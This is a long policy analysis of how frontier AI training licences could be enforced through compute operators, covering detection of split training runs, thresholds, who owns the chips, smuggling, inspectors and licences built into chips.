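Customers could remove some of the operator's doubt about their workload by using confidential computing, which runs a program inside a sealed part of a chip called a trusted execution environment. Even the machine's owner cannot look inside it. The chip signs a statement about the program, and the operator checks the signature. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, as do many data-center processors from AMD and Intel.

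Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer could use verification techniques to prove that it had run a particular safety test and obtained a certain result, or that it had not trained on a certain dataset. The developer might also be able to prove how much compute a training run had used. As of 2024, these techniques had not been fully validated in commercial use, and researchers had studied proofs about training less than proofs about finished models. One published method for checking training data still required the developer to show sensitive data to the checker.

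The most useful proof for a licence check would be that a cluster had only served users. The chip can identify the program, but someone the operator trusts must first have examined it and confirmed that it cannot train a model. The proof would also have to cover every chip the customer rents, because the customer could otherwise train on the rest. In reinforcement learning, a program that generates answers for training may be identical to one that serves the public, so the customer would also have to prove where the answers went.

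### Testing purpose or size

A law could apply by purpose, requiring a licence for frontier training, or by size, requiring every customer with more than a certain number of chips to explain its workload. The choice matters most if the majority of large clusters run models for users rather than train them. Reliable figures are scarce, but SiliconANGLE (2026) repeats an unsourced projection that serving users and similar work would take 65% of AI compute in 2026.

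Suppose 100 customers have clusters above the size limit, of which 90 serve users and 10 train frontier models. If Rahman and Tajdari's detector were as accurate for whole clusters as it was in their experiment, a purpose test would identify almost all of the 10 and wrongly flag about three of the 90. If all 10 disguised their work as well as the hardest case in the experiment, the purpose test might identify only four. A size test would flag all 100 customers, regardless of any disguise.

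Purpose tests have another weakness, because not all training is frontier training. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for only a small fraction of AI companies' spending on research and development compute. Much of the rest goes on experiments and smaller models. An operator that recognises training on 100,000 chips must still determine whether this is one large run or hundreds of small ones. Network records like those Jiang and colleagues used could help, but the purpose test would then depend on the size of each run.

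A size test has the opposite weakness, because a developer can avoid it by using a smaller cluster for longer. If the limit were 10,000 H100 chips, a developer just below it could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and 10^26 in about 289 days, at 40% utilisation. A limit on chip-hours would close this gap, but it would also cover still more companies that serve users. The limit must also account for the type of chip, since 10,000 newer chips may do the work of many more H100s. The US rule on remote access to chips also includes a size test.

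Each test partly makes up for the other's errors, so it makes sense to use size to decide whom to question and evidence of purpose to check the answers. Heim and colleagues propose a similar approach. The provider would question only customers whose hardware is powerful enough for frontier training, and would investigate further where the technical signals were unclear. A chatbot company would then have to make a declaration but would not need a training licence, and a customer flagged by mistake would be questioned before anyone cut off its service.

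The operator would have to keep checking, because a cluster that serves users one month can train a model the next. With weekly checks, a customer who switched the whole example cluster to training just after one check could reach 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP before the next. If the operator checked only every 90 days, the customer could finish the entire run.

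## Training runs split across several operators

A developer without a licence might rent a modest cluster from each of many operators, so that none of them sees a run large enough to require a licence. New training methods have made it easier to split a run this way since 2023, but the largest published run over the internet used only about a thousandth of the compute of a frontier model. Splitting a frontier run would waste much of the compute and leave traces at many companies. No operator could recognise the run from its own records, so an authority would have to combine the records of several operators.

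### Deposits just under the limit

Banks face the same problem, which they call structuring. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and a customer with $90,000 might try to avoid a report by making ten deposits of $9,000. Federal law makes this a crime even if the customer earned the money honestly. A bank must add up the cash deposits made at all its branches on the same day if it knows they come from the same customer. It also looks for suspicious patterns over longer periods, such as repeated deposits just below $10,000.

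Deposits spread across ten banks are harder to detect, because each bank sees only $9,000. Banks send their reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury, which can connect the reports, but only if some of the banks noticed something worth reporting.

Licence thresholds for AI would create the same temptation. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a developer could divide the example run of 100,000 chips among four operators, and each would see only 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the developer would need 32 rentals. A cautious developer might rent only 760 chips from each operator to avoid the early warnings that Egan and Heim propose. It would then need 132 rentals of 90 days, each supplying about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

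### Why chips have to keep in touch

Splitting a training run across operators is harder than splitting a $90,000 deposit into ten of $9,000, because ten clusters that train separately produce ten weaker models. In ordinary pre-training, the chips have to exchange results before any of them can continue, which happens several times a second according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Connections inside a data center carry tens to hundreds of gigabytes a second (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026), while a home internet connection may be a thousand times slower.

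Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through an example with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). Its training took about 235,000 updates. If each site had to send and receive every parameter as a 32-bit number over a home connection of 60 megabits per second, one update would take:

2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 ÷ (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

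The whole run would last more than 5,000 years. Data centers have faster connections, but even at 100 gigabits per second, the exchanges alone would take over three years.

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. It works in four steps:

1. Each site receives a copy of the model.
2. It trains the copy on its own data for many steps without contacting the others.
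3. It sends out the difference between the weights it started with and the weights it has now.
4. The system averages the differences from all sites, uses the average to update the shared model, and begins again.

DiLoCo's performance fell only slightly with 500 steps between exchanges. At that interval, a run like DeepSeek-V3's would need about 470 exchanges, which would take 56 hours in total at 100 gigabits per second.

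Later methods also make each exchange smaller. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site sent only its largest changes, rounded to 2-bit numbers, and saved the rest for later rounds. This shrank the messages by a factor of more than 146.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that removes most of the waiting. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, so a slow or broken site doesn't hold up the rest. In tests with eight groups of chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters, the method performed about as well as ordinary training while using roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. It also worked with two generations of Google's chips in the same run, which would help a developer that had to use whatever chips each operator could spare.

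Honest developers also have reasons to split their training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends Decoupled DiLoCo for using cheap temporary capacity at Amazon, Google and Microsoft at the same time and working around outages. A licensing law therefore couldn't treat every run split across several operators as evasion.

### The largest runs over the internet

The table shows four runs that used ordinary internet connections. The FLOP figures for the last three assume six operations per parameter for each training token (a word or part of a word).

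| Run | Parameters | Total FLOP | Sites | Efficiency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 at once, with eight H100 chips each | 18% of the time went on exchanges |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 at once, mostly with eight B200 chips each | 5.5% of the time went on exchanges |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributors' machines over 40 days, mostly with consumer chips | 37% less efficient than a cluster of H100s |
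| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 single A100 chips in five data centers | 35% slower while training, and 18% of the time went on exchanges |

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that such training can produce a useful model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a conventional data center on nearly twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B may have had better training data, which could have made up for some of the loss from splitting the training. They also tested an early version of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that another group had trained over the internet on slightly more text than Covenant-72B. It scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers.

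Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B were smaller runs that used another approach, in which each machine holds only part of the model. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls the run a demonstration of the system, and the team stopped it after about two days to save money.

All these runs used far less compute than frontier training runs. Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. The largest active network that Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second and would have needed about 11 years for the example run. The compute used in training over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates it would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that these projects can gather enough chips this decade.

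That doubt applies to volunteers and small companies. A rich developer that had been refused a licence could pay for the chips, and would be limited mainly by the efficiency lost in splitting the run and the risk of discovery.

### What the rentals would cost

The time lost in exchanges is only part of the waste, because DiLoCo's models also learn less from the same compute as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is like dividing the compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a developer with N sites would need this much more compute to get an equally good model:

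extra factor = 1.5^(log N ÷ log 8)

The table applies this rule to the example run, which would cost $432 million at a single site at $2 per chip-hour.

| Number of rentals | Compute needed | Total cost | FLOP per rental before the correction | FLOP per rental after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 times as much | $570 million | 7.8 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^26 |
| 32 | 2.0 times | $850 million | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
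| 132 | 2.6 times | $1.1 billion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 6.1 × 10^24 |

The developer would therefore need more chips or more time. With four rentals, it would now exceed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP at every operator, and with 32 rentals it would exceed 10^25 at every operator. With 132, it would stay below 10^25 but trigger a warning at 50% of that threshold. It could avoid the warning by adding more sites, but each would reduce efficiency further.

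The rule extrapolates from eight sites to 132, so the last row is uncertain. Newer methods may do better. *SPICE* (2026), for example, limits the loss of quality by having each site exchange fewer numbers with more partners, but the published runs never joined 132 sites of this size. Cruz, who is developing the rival approach, expects diminishing returns beyond a couple of dozen sites. Even if splitting did not make training any less effective, a developer would still have to manage 132 suppliers.

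### Who would notice

Each operator would see a customer spending about $3.3 million in 90 days, or $8.5 million if it stayed long enough to make up for the lost quality. Neither sum would be remarkable. If the developer used its own name everywhere, two operators would find it as soon as they compared customer lists, provided the law allowed them to. Shell companies would hide the connection, and experiments by Findley and colleagues suggest they are not hard to obtain. But the developer would need more than a hundred, each with a believable reason to rent 760 chips. If it couldn't find 132 operators with spare capacity, it would have to place several orders with one operator, whose ownership checks might then connect them.

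The developer's bank would see more than any single cloud operator, because it would see payments to dozens of cloud companies, or to dozens of new firms that passed the money on. The bank would not know what the chips were doing, but a company that had recently failed to get a licence would be an obvious one to ask about.

The run's data traffic would also follow a pattern. For a model with a trillion parameters, a full set of 32-bit parameter updates takes up 4 terabytes. Compressed as strongly as Covenant-72B's updates, it would take up about 27 gigabytes, a small amount for a data center to send. An operator might notice a customer sending out a similar amount at regular intervals, but backups can look like that too. Matching intervals at many operators would be stronger evidence, but no operator could see them alone.

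The sites also need somewhere to exchange their updates. Covenant-72B's participants uploaded theirs to Cloudflare storage, so one company handled traffic from every site. With 132 sites, the storage provider would receive about 3.6 terabytes per exchange. It may be the private firm best placed to detect a split run, but it would not be renting out any chips, so a law aimed at compute operators might overlook it.

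Dedicated cables would be even easier to trace, because the network company that designs such a connection knows which sites it joins. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers about 1,000 kilometres apart at more than 96% of the speed of a single site, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across sites thousands of kilometres apart. Large companies can build or order dedicated connections for such runs. Internet2's *Building hyperscale infrastructure for AI research* describes one that carries 57.6 terabits per second between two data centers.

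Using more rentals gives investigators more chances to trace one back to the developer. If they have only a 5% chance of tracing any one rental, their chance of tracing at least one of 132 is 1 − 0.95^132, or more than 99%. This assumes that somebody is investigating and that the chances are independent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a disguise that works at one operator may work at all of them.

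### Adding up the pieces

Legislators could respond in several ways, some of which need information from outside the operator.

| Measure | Information needed | Cost to ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each customer | The operator's own billing records | Almost none |
| Threshold for each corporate group | Ownership records, which the operator must obtain from customers and registries | Separate businesses with the same owner may need a licence together |
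| Pooled reports | Records from all operators | An authority learns how much compute they buy, and from whom |
| Look-back period | The operator's older records, or everyone's if combined with pooling | Steady users may eventually pass the threshold |
| Lower threshold | The operator's own billing records | More companies and universities need licences |
| Duties on resellers and marketplaces | Resellers' records of their own customers | Identity checks and slower access |

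**Corporate groups.** Applying the threshold to a corporate group's combined orders would stop a developer from dividing an order among its subsidiaries at the same operator. The law would have to define a group carefully. If owning a quarter of the shares were enough, twenty AI start-ups could count as one customer because the same investor had a stake that size in each. The measure would not stop a developer from splitting an order into 132 rentals at 132 operators.

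Pooled reports address the problem most directly, but the reporting limit would have to be well below the licence threshold, or operators would have nothing to report. For example, under Executive Order 14110, as Heim and colleagues describe it, US providers were to report foreign customers that trained highly capable models, but a provider hosting a small share of the run might have no reason to think the customer was training such a model.

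Operators could instead report every customer that used more than 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, the output of about 320 H100s. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI compute at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if customers had rented all of it in the smallest reportable amounts, operators would have filed fewer than 50,000 reports a quarter. The stock has grown since, but an authority with good software could still search the reports for shared owners, directors, payers and start dates.

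Many matches would be innocent, since a shared payer might be a charity, for example. The research group behind the Marin project is training a 535-billion-parameter model with compute donated by a foundation, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The authority should therefore treat a match as a reason to ask questions. Its database would be as sensitive as the register of licences, so it should hold names and chip-hours but no technical details. The database would have gaps wherever a government refused to share its operators' reports.

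**Look-back periods.** Banks can add up cash deposits by the day, but an AI training run lasts for months, and a developer could move a half-trained model from one operator to another. The authority would need to add up a customer's computing use over a longer period. A customer that keeps 760 H100s busy takes about 381 days to reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a one-year period would leave it just below. A two-year period would include it even if it had used the chips only to answer its users' questions, not to train a model. Look-back periods work best when operators' reports are pooled and there is some evidence of what the chips were doing.

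Lowering the threshold to 2 × 10^24 FLOP would cover each of the 132 rentals without any pooling. It would also cover the Marin project. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that Marin is using 11 Nvidia systems, with 792 chips in total, for about three months and expects to perform 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Marin publishes its code, data and results as it goes, so a licence would reveal little that isn't already public, but the project would still have to apply for one. A developer could also respond by splitting its run further, but under Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites, the example run would need 6,250 clusters and, by Epoch AI's rule, more than five times the compute.

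**Resellers and marketplaces.** An operator that rents 10,000 chips to a reseller may not know that a dozen firms use them. Online marketplaces combine spare chips from many owners, which makes it easy to place many small orders. A US export rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets a precedent for making middlemen check their users. As a condition of licences for certain chips sold to China, the recipient must screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones. For AI licences, resellers could report customers' identities and chip-hours to the authority without revealing them to the operator, which may compete for the same customers. The reports need not include a student who rents one chip for an afternoon, as long as the marketplace keeps a running total for each customer.

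Adding up compute by customer fails when the participants really are independent. At least 70 took part in Covenant-72B, and each could truthfully have told its operator that it was using only a few chips. The authority would have to add up compute by training run instead. It could require customers above the reporting limit to name the run their chips serve, and make a false answer an offence, as structuring is. For participants below the limit, the duty would have to fall on the organiser. Pluralis-8B's participants owned their machines, but Pluralis Research ran the service that admitted them, so it could have counted their compute and applied for a licence. An organiser who was anonymous or out of the authority's reach would escape this duty, and the run's participants might each be too small for any operator to report.

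## How much AI compute is not rented from a cloud provider

At the end of 2025, at least a quarter of the world's AI compute was used by the company that owned it, so there was no outside operator to check for a licence. Google, Meta and SpaceX train their leading models mostly on their own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, largely from companies that have invested in them. Other companies could therefore have cut off about half of the compute that the five leading American developers used, but companies with no large stake in the developer they supplied could have cut off only about a tenth. Outside inspectors could close much of this gap in enforcement. Licences built into chips might eventually help too, but not with the chips already installed.

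### Owners and users

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips. The best counts come from Epoch AI, which estimates separately who owns the chips and who uses them. It estimates ownership by dividing chip makers' reported sales among buyers, using company accounts and analysts' estimates. It counts chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and compares them by their speed on 8-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the chips totalled about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million were running, because new chips take weeks or months to install.

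The hyperscalers' 71% share of this compute overstates what a licence check on cloud customers would cover, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts all the chips a company owns, including those it uses itself. Meta had no cloud business, so it used all of its 2.3 million H100-equivalents itself. Google owned about 5 million and has disclosed that roughly half of its AI compute goes to its cloud division. With the other half of Google's chips and SpaceX's 550,000, companies used about 5.4 million H100-equivalents themselves, or 27% of the world total. The actual share must be higher, because Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese companies also use some of their own chips, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* mentions another 120,000 H100-equivalents at the carmaker Tesla.

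*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* excludes chips sold to China, chips owned by companies without a cloud business, and compute set aside for the leading American developers. It estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million were available for anyone else to rent.

These totals could be wrong by a fair amount. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until April 2026, an error in its Oracle data added around a million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the total.

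The figures on use are even rougher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers all the compute used by five American developers, from research to answering users' questions. OpenAI has disclosed how much power its data centers can draw, which Epoch AI converted into chips. The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors how much capacity Anthropic had. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to judge how much compute each parent company gives its AI laboratory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts this at 46% of Google's chips in operation and 52% of Meta's, and says these figures involve a good deal of guesswork.

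| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Where the compute came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, with perhaps 0.09 million rented |
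| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own data centers |

Company filings are more reliable on money and contracts, but they seldom include chip counts. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that the company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, and that by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started.

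The counts also go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more computing power than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### Who could refuse

An operator's willingness to turn a developer away probably depends on what else connects the two companies. The table sorts compute by that relationship.

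| Arrangement | Examples | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Who could stop an unlicensed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented from a company with no large stake in the developer | OpenAI from Oracle and CoreWeave | 0.4–0.7 million | The operator |
| Rented from an investor | OpenAI from Microsoft; Anthropic from Amazon and Google | 2.3–2.5 million | The operator, at a cost to its own investment |
| Used by the owner's AI laboratory | Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | 3.1 million | Only the owner |
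| The developer's own or leased chips in another company's building | Anthropic's new TPUs | Little among these five developers | The company that runs the building |
| State and military clusters | US national laboratories | No reliable total | The government that owns them |
| Smuggled chips | Nvidia chips taken to China | 0.66 million (0.29–1.6 million) | Nobody, until someone finds them |

The first row is a rough calculation. Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 and 510,000 in March 2026. CoreWeave had about 780,000 running at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI infers that OpenAI provided a fifth of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026, which suggests that OpenAI was using about another 160,000 there. Even these operators would find it hard to refuse OpenAI, since it is Oracle's largest cloud customer.

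Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, own part of it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns prospective shareholders that the three might put their own compute needs first, or learn things about its business that help them compete. Stopping Anthropic's training would lose them money as investors but might benefit them as competitors. Their shares probably give them little direct control, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock held primarily by strategic business partners.

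In 2026 Anthropic also began renting from SpaceX. The price is $1.25 billion a month and either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026). The example run of 100,000 chips would last as long as that notice period, so a licensing law would have to let the operator stop sooner than the contract allows. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the combined price with a later agreement at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity.

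Companies can move between renting and owning AI compute in either direction. xAI trained its Grok 2 model on chips that Oracle owned, then built its own data centers. A developer that feared a cloud provider would refuse to serve it could do the same if it had the money. In 2026 xAI's parent company rented all of its first large site, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. The site's 300,000 H100-equivalents were about 5% of the compute that the five developers had been using. Even Google, which probably owns more AI compute than any other company, agreed to rent from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to a passage of the filing that robonomics reproduces in *SpaceX*.

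OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute and the rented part of Meta's add up to 3.0 million of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents in the table of developers, or 49%. Their share would be 30% if every estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic were at the bottom of its range and every other estimate at the top, and 64% in the opposite case. Operators without a large stake in the developer could refuse to supply 8–12% of the compute.

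A licence would apply to training, but these figures include serving users. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Anthropic used most of its compute for research and training, and serving customers took less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If research and training took 60% of Anthropic's compute, half of OpenAI's, between half and all of Meta's and SpaceXAI's, and a million H100-equivalents at Google DeepMind, then OpenAI and Anthropic would account for 38–47% of the total. Their share is therefore similar with or without the chips that serve users, though nobody outside the companies can say how much compute went to frontier runs.

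Chinese developers' reliance on rented compute is harder to measure, because Epoch AI does not yet estimate how much compute they use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of it comes from domestic companies or from rentals over the internet. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is one of Oracle's cloud customers, so an American operator could refuse to serve it. Alibaba, like Google, develops models and runs a large cloud of its own. Neither Epoch AI's count nor ChinaTalk's shows how DeepSeek and other Chinese developers divide their training between owned and rented machines.

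The figures for governments are no better. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support, but Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that companies seem to own most of the machines. Those companies could check licences like any other operator. But a government could exempt a military cluster from the law or keep it secret.

### Chips that have disappeared

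Anyone who runs smuggled chips has good reason not to report the customers who use them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute.

The researchers reached this figure in two ways. First, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations, failed deliveries and undiscovered cases gave about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000. The final range is wide mainly because investigators may have found anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths of the diverted chips. Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in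 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Two cases account for about 90% of the alleged chips. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth. Journalists found that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The allegations are largely unproven, but if the suspicion about Megaspeed is right, chips were diverted from a cloud provider, the kind of company that a licence check relies on.

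In principle, 660,000 H100-equivalents could carry out six runs like the example at once. But the chips would have to be in a few large clusters, and one dealer described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips. Large diversions like the one in the Supermicro case are therefore more worrying than sales by the many small dealers, even though small dealers are harder to find.

### When the operator is the developer

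When Meta trains a model on its own chips, a manager assigns the chips to a team without an order, a contract or a bill. The records that make a cloud customer visible, above all billing records, exist only if the company chooses to keep them or the law requires it to. According to SpaceX's filing, the company was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II, where it was also renting capacity to Anthropic. If data-center operators had to enforce licences, SpaceX would have to check both its own licence and its rival's, which could be awkward.

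A company with a large fleet of chips could also hide a run among its other work. Epoch AI estimates that Meta was using about 800,000 H100-equivalents to choose posts and advertisements for its users at the end of 2025. The example run would need only an eighth of them, and a burst of training there would not look odd because choosing posts also involves training large models. At Google, the run would take up 3% of the chips in operation.

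Heim and colleagues define an operator to include companies that supply their own compute, which deals with the legal side of the problem. Meta would need a licence for its own frontier runs and would have to keep the same records as a cloud provider. This is useful because it gives employees something definite to report and prosecutors a false record to look for. But companies could still falsify their records, as BNP Paribas did when it altered its payment messages despite a clear legal duty.

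A company could go further and give the check to a compliance unit outside its AI laboratory. The unit would control the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, so that no job above a certain size could start without the unit's approval. This should prevent runs that begin through haste or carelessness, and it would add little work, since even the largest developers carry out few frontier runs. It would do much less to stop a chief executive who wanted the run to go ahead. BNP Paribas, for example, carried on despite its compliance officer's warning. The unit would be stronger if the regulator alone could dismiss its head.

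### Sellers, landlords and power companies

Another approach is to put duties on the companies that self-suppliers still depend on. The few companies that sell advanced AI chips could refuse to supply a buyer that had trained without a licence, and could tell the licensing authority where each large delivery went. Nvidia already visits some buyers. It sent staff to one site because the order was so large, at $120 million, but they were there to check that the equipment was properly installed, and Epoch AI counts those chips among the ones allegedly smuggled. Inspectors looking for diversion might have asked different questions or returned a year later.

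A seller loses most of its control over chips once it delivers them. A company that designs its own chips may also have no independent seller. The duty would then have to fall on its manufacturer, which could be Broadcom for Google's TPUs.

Landlords stay involved for longer, but it may be unclear which company counts as the landlord. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the ownership of Anthropic's new data centers:

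- A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys more than a gigawatt's worth of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
- Broadcom has promised to cover much of the lenders' loss if Anthropic stops paying.
- At the Lake Mariner site, companies sponsored by the developer TeraWulf own the buildings.
- Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic.
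- Google has promised to support the rent if Fluidstack fails to pay it.

Each of these companies could claim that another was the operator, so the law would have to name one. Fluidstack seems the best choice because it provides operating services, not just financing or buildings. But it would be reluctant to act, because the whole arrangement depends on Anthropic's payments. If those stopped, Google and Broadcom might have to cover the debts. Anthropic expects data centers of this kind to provide a growing share of its compute, so the choice of operator will matter more each year.

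Power companies would be cruder enforcers. Epoch AI's figures for CoreWeave imply that each H100, with its share of the other equipment, draws about 1,470 watts, so the example cluster would need around 147 megawatts before cooling. A supplier would certainly notice such a load and could report it. But it could not tell what the chips were doing, and cutting the power would also stop every lawful job in the building. A site with its own generators may have no outside supplier to report it or cut its power.

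### Inspectors

Outside inspectors could check a company's account of its own computing work by comparing the chips it had bought with those in its buildings, and the scheduler's records with their own measurements of power and network traffic. The detectors needed to interpret these measurements are still unproven on large clusters.

Inspection is practical because few companies are involved: of the five leading American developers, only Google, Meta and SpaceXAI mainly supply their own compute. But inspectors would need access to all of each company's data centers, since a visit to one building would reveal nothing about a run in another. They would also learn valuable secrets, so the companies would have reason to insist on strict rules about what inspectors could copy or take away.

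Inspection requires no new kind of chip and could begin with the machines already installed. Its main limit is political, since a government that wanted an unlicensed run to succeed could keep inspectors out. Inspectors also couldn't visit a secret site unless somebody found it.

### Licences built into chips

A chip could also enforce the licence itself, by refusing to work without a current one. The signatures would be the same kind that an operator would check on a digital licence. One possible design works like this:

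1. The manufacturer gives each chip, or a security processor beside it, its own secret key and the licensing authority's public key.
2. When the chip needs a new licence, it generates a random number and sends it to the authority with proof of its identity.
3. The authority signs a short file that contains this number and an allowance of computation.
4. The chip checks the signature and the number, then counts the operations it performs.
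5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until another licence arrives.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Counting operations avoids the need for a clock, which the owner might be able to turn back. To be able to stop the example run within a week, the authority would give each chip about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP at a time and renew the allowance 12 times.

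This design limits what each chip does, but not what many chips do together. The owner of 100,000 chips with allowances for answering users' questions could use them to train a model instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes blocking large training runs specifically, which is harder because the hardware must determine how many chips are sharing a job.

The owner also keeps the chips in its own building for years and can try to open or alter them. An attack on the authority could stop lawful work everywhere, including in hospitals and banks. Other governments would be reluctant to buy chips that a foreign authority could switch off. Requiring signatures from several governments would ease that fear, with the usual risk that a minority of them could block decisions by refusing to sign.

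Some components of secure devices, such as the H100's signed statements about its programs, are already on the market, but Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the devices themselves were still two to five years away. The law lags behind the technology. The US rule on remote access attaches an export licence to the sale of a chip, and the 2026 US bills, as reported, would not make chips stop working when a licence expired.

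Even a perfect design would apply only to new chips. If the world's 20 million H100-equivalents grew 2.5-fold a year, there would be about 125 million by the end of 2027, the earliest date in Scher and colleagues' range. If every chip sold after that needed a licence to run, and no older chips wore out, the older chips would still provide 40% of the world's compute after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. The example run would need fewer than one in a thousand of them. Owners may keep old chips for a long time. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave will retire no chips in 2026, because demand for older models remains strong.

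Manufacturers could try to add a licence to old chips through a software update, but owners could refuse to install it, and software is easier to remove than hardware. An authority might do better to offer new chips in exchange for old ones. In the meantime, it would still depend on sales records and inspectors to locate the old chips. Chips from manufacturers outside the scheme would be a smaller gap at first, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. However, a government that stayed out would have a strong reason to increase that production.

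## The US rule on remote access to AI chips

Since 19 November 2026, a data center outside the United States has needed an American licence to rent large numbers of advanced US chips to Chinese companies. The limit is about 760 Nvidia H100s, which is small by the standards of frontier AI. Of the laws already in force, this rule most resembles the proposed licence check, because it can oblige a foreign operator to turn a customer away. But whether the rule applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so the same operator would not need this licence to rent 100,000 chips to an American developer for a reckless training run.

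### Why renting was legal

Export controls traditionally apply to things that cross a border. When a company in Shanghai rents a server in Singapore, the chips stay in Singapore and only data travels. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power in this way was not subject to its regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data center could therefore lawfully rent a Chinese company the use of chips that nobody could have shipped to that company without a licence.

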